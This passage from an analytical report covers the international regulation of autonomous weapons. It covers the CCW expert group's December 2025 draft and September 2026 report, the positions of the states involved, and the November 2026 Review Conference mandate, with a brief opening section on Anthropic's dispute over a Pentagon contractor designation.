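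The department had asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and gave itself until 30 September to end its dealings with the company. Other contractors have to remove the products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. So the refusal may have kept Claude out of some weapons work, but it did not limit what the department could do with another company's model.

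On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The second designation remains in force for now.

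## The United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons

Unlike a contract or a national directive, a treaty could set the same limits for many armies. States have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. An agreed text is therefore good evidence of the minimum that all parties, including Russia, the United States and China, will accept, but most of them may want something different.

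### From expert meetings to a draft

The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work the next year. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

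An attempt to start treaty negotiations failed in December 2021 at the Sixth Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold every five years. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries in favour of new law and blamed the failure mainly on Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States had suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead, but few delegations supported it.

The group's yearly mandates also slowed it. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, describes how delegates each year kept the wording everyone accepted, discarded the rest and began again. In late 2023 the parties gave the group three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary declaration. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then worked from a single "rolling text", which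 delegates revised over the rest of the mandate.

The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, has passed a resolution on these weapons every year since 2023. The December 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Perrin, 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, and the word "instrument" makes them easy to support because a government can vote for one and still oppose a binding treaty in Geneva.

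### The December draft and the September report

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair proposed stopping the clock that evening because the text was unfinished, and Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The natural comparison is the *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which had provisionally accepted its wording. The following week, the chair and many delegations described the result to a preparatory committee, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is an automatic transcript of their remarks. Their accounts and Human Rights Watch's list of deletions establish most of what changed, but what happened to a few clauses remains uncertain.

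| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026, as participants describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Weapons and technology that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks | What a system "is capable of" doing, with added wording on a "specific group of targets" |
| Prohibited use | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL remain |
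| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States to refrain if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | Removed |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | Not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists |
| Scale of operation | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Not among the deletions that Human Rights Watch lists |
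| Changes that the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant changes without human intervention | Missing or incomplete, according to France |
| Review of modified weapons | Review after any modification with a significant impact on targeting or effects | No agreement, according to France and the United States |

Most of the prohibitions restate existing law. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, published a post arguing that the whole report does little more than this. The chair cut a paragraph on manufacture and transfer, which would have applied before anyone uses a weapon. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria, Belgium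 and Brazil regretted the cut. The final version also omits references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch.

This is a serious gap for uncrewed guns and boats, because engineers have to design an interlock or a round counter into the weapon before it reaches an operator. The text apparently still includes legal reviews of new weapons, with each state following its own obligations.

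During the last week, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair, the United States and Türkiye later referred to "control and human judgment", which suggests that the group attached "human" only to "judgment". If so, a government could argue that software may exercise some of the control. According to Just Security, the draft before delegates in late August also specified that the requirement "does not imply constant direct human control". A commander who gives a howitzer an area and a time limit, then stops watching, could plausibly claim to control it indirectly.

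The July draft required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC. States had added this wording after December, but the final report also omits all four terms, along with a reference to ethical considerations that was already in the December text. The chair had warned on 3 September that some delegations did not regard terms in this part of the draft as agreed concepts in IHL. Traceability would have been especially useful to investigators.

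### Limits on time, area and engagements

The limit on the "number of engagements" is the most important one in the December draft for weapons that load themselves. It covers engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously, but the draft gives no number and does not define an engagement. If an uncrewed K9A2 howitzer fired all its ready rounds at one enemy gun, that might count as one engagement. A limit of one engagement would then stop the howitzer from firing at a second target but not from emptying its magazine at the first. A careful army would also need to limit the rounds per engagement.

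The draft is equally unspecific about limits on duration and area. It says states "should" restrict both, so an army could formally comply while permitting a weapon to fire autonomously for a month. Some flexibility is sensible, since a period that is safe for a minefield-like barrier at sea might be much too long for a gun near a village. But because the draft neither gives numbers nor requires states to publish their own, other governments could not tell whether an army had set a real limit.

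Just Security reports that before its last session, the group had reached consensus on non-binding measures of this kind, including limits on engagements and self-deactivation. Some version of them therefore probably survived. Participants disagree about how practical the final version is. The chair told the preparatory committee that the report specifies how people exercise control, while Panama's delegate complained that it lacked measures on applying human judgment and control in practice.

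The "and/or" in the December draft's deactivation clause weakens it, because a gun that can switch itself off would comply even if nobody could call it off while an enemy jammed its link. The words "in a timely manner" apply only to deactivation from outside, so the draft does not specify how soon the gun would have to switch itself off.

Evidence conflicts on whether the group kept the clause on changes to a weapon's mission. Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to keep an assurance that only a human could change a system's target and mission parameters. On the last evening Türkiye's delegate referred to a paragraph on mission parameters, but a week later France's delegate listed limits on such changes among the missing elements. The group may have dropped the clause in the final hours, or kept a version that France considered too weak. Its loss would matter because it was one of the few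 parts of the draft that directly addressed an AI system exceeding its instructions.

### What a weapon "is capable of"

A few hours before the adoption, the chair read into the record how the group understood its characterisation of autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to all of it. Neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered wording based on both but had not adopted it.

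No delegation disputed this reading at the time. Only Türkiye asked for the floor. Its delegate began by saying that she would not talk about that paragraph, although she later called the characterisation descriptive and open to revision. The chair's statement is not part of the characterisation, but if a treaty later used the same words, lawyers could cite the statement as evidence of what the negotiators meant.

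Outsiders can also apply a test based on capability more easily than one based on use, because engineers can sometimes learn from a weapon's wreckage what its software could do. On the chair's reading, that evidence would be enough to classify a Kargu-2 as autonomous, though it would not show who decided to attack in Libya.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. A class of targets from which the system itself chooses does not qualify, so a weapon that chooses in this way remains within the characterisation. The American directive makes almost the same distinction.

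In these records, neither the chair nor the delegations discussed how this would apply to weapons like those in the earlier sections, so any conclusions about them are inferences.

A close-in gun such as Phalanx falls within the characterisation because it has an automatic mode, even though navies bought it to shoot down missiles. Under the December draft, a system stays within the characterisation even when people use it in a way that kills nobody. The gun would presumably stay within it in manual mode too, since a sailor can switch it back to automatic. This would not make Phalanx illegal, but the navy would have to be able to anticipate and limit the gun's effects, which is easier in open ocean than beside an airport. The December draft also left room to exclude certain types of system later, and missile defence would be an obvious candidate.

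An automatic howitzer that fires at coordinates from an observer falls outside the characterisation, even if nobody touches it between the order and the shot, because it neither identifies nor selects a target. How it loads is irrelevant. A howitzer whose software can also search an area is a harder case. If its commander orders it to fire only at one known battery, the sentence about specific groups suggests that it is outside, but the emphasis on capability suggests that it is inside, because the same gun could be given a broader order the next day. Treating it as inside seems the better reading, because otherwise a weapon's status would change with every order, which is hard to reconcile with the chair's insistence on what a system can do.

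The same uncertainty affects BONUS shells, whose submunitions select a vehicle after the gun has fired. Gunners might aim them at a column an observer has identified, or at a wood where armour is likely to be hiding.

An uncrewed ship that navigates itself is outside the characterisation if a remote operator picks each target and launches each missile. It would be covered if its software could find and attack new targets after losing contact with the operator, even if the navy had promised never to use that function. It is less clear whether a function that exists but is locked, as on the Super aEgis II sentry gun, is covered, though a broad reading of "capable" would include it. If "capable" also included anything a software update could add, it would cover almost any turret with a camera and a motor, and governments that buy such turrets would be unlikely to agree to that.

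### Why the states disagree

In September, Russia's delegate told the preparatory committee that he knew of no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. He wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and called work on the subject elsewhere counterproductive. Russia can block a text in the CCW but lost a vote in the General Assembly by 166 to 3, which may explain why it prefers the CCW.

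The United States has been more willing to work on wording. Its delegate called the characterisation and the paragraphs on human judgment major advances. But the United States rejects "meaningful human control" as a legal requirement because it says the phrase means different things to different states. It asked for a mandate lasting several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. There is a good case for such a mandate, since deciding when a software update needs a new legal review takes engineers as well as diplomats. It would also delay any decision on binding rules, which the United States opposes.

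Türkiye recorded the most detailed reservations of the states discussed here. It joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the report refers only to obligations a state already has. This matters to Türkiye because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. Türkiye also wanted it understood that:

- a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, including to protect itself;
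- states need not share source code or training data;
- the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

The self-protection point would cover a drone boat that returns fire by itself, as the American exemption for uncrewed vessels does. Türkiye's arms industry, which includes the maker of the Kargu-2, gives it a commercial reason to avoid tighter rules, though its delegate did not cite that reason.

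China supports a binding instrument, but only "when conditions are ripe". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, this means once states have agreed on definitions and scope. The September characterisation seems to meet part of that requirement, but it is much broader than China's own five-part definition, so China can still argue that the conditions are not ripe. At the preparatory committee, its delegate asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

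Austria wanted negotiations to start at once. Its delegate said the report fell well below expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The first argument is only partly convincing, because the last three years of talks produced a characterisation that the group had failed to agree on for most of a decade. The second is stronger, because under the September report two armies could field the same gun in the same way and only one might regard it as adequately controlled.

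The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but that August it proposed adding two rules. One would ban using autonomous weapons to target people, who may be wounded or surrendering, and the other would limit targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. The December draft had limited targets to "military objects", but the July draft no longer did.

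After the November conference, the ICRC was still calling for a ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons. A ground robot that fires at people it detects would fall within the September characterisation, but nothing in the accounts of the report suggests that it prohibits such robots as a class. Their users would have to show that each attack complied with IHL, as they would with any other weapon.

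### The Review Conference of November 2026

Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the treaty's 128 parties. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

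The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, relaying Reuters. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the parties had settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

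A News reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. As long as the group works by consensus, any government that opposes binding rules can block a recommendation for them in 2028.

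The delay matters because armies are not waiting for an agreement. The US Army wants to field "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, about when the group is due to finish. For many of these weapons, engineers will probably have settled how permission to fire is given before states agree on what that permission should involve.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want a treaty sooner have several options, one of which is to use the CCW's own rules. Under Article 8(2), the parties must hold a conference to negotiate a new protocol if a majority of them, and at least 18, agree. According to Just Security, there are probably enough supporters already, and the count of 70 parties supports this. In September, Panama's delegate suggested exploring Article 8. However, using Article 8 might only start negotiations, because opponents could attend the conference and would expect it to adopt a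 protocol by consensus.

Another option is to negotiate in the General Assembly or at a separate conference, where no single state would have a veto. States wrote the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

Such a treaty could affect who buys and sells autonomous guns, although it would not stop the armies most likely to use them. If many of the countries that have bought Hanwha's K9 howitzer agreed not to acquire a version that selects its own targets in an unsupervised area, the company would have less reason to develop one. Campaigners can also use a treaty to press governments that have not signed it, but that pressure is much weaker in wartime.

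Just Security warns that separate rules could divide military alliances. A NATO member that had joined the treaty might have to withdraw its troops from an operation in which an ally used autonomous artillery. The difficulty is real, but NATO has operated with a similar one since most of its members gave up cluster munitions and the United States did not.

Some supporters of a treaty want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa wanted the Review Conference to authorise negotiations, but its delegate warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the CCW brings together states with very different military interests. Governments that share this view will have to decide how long to keep working in a forum where the main opponents of a binding treaty can block one.
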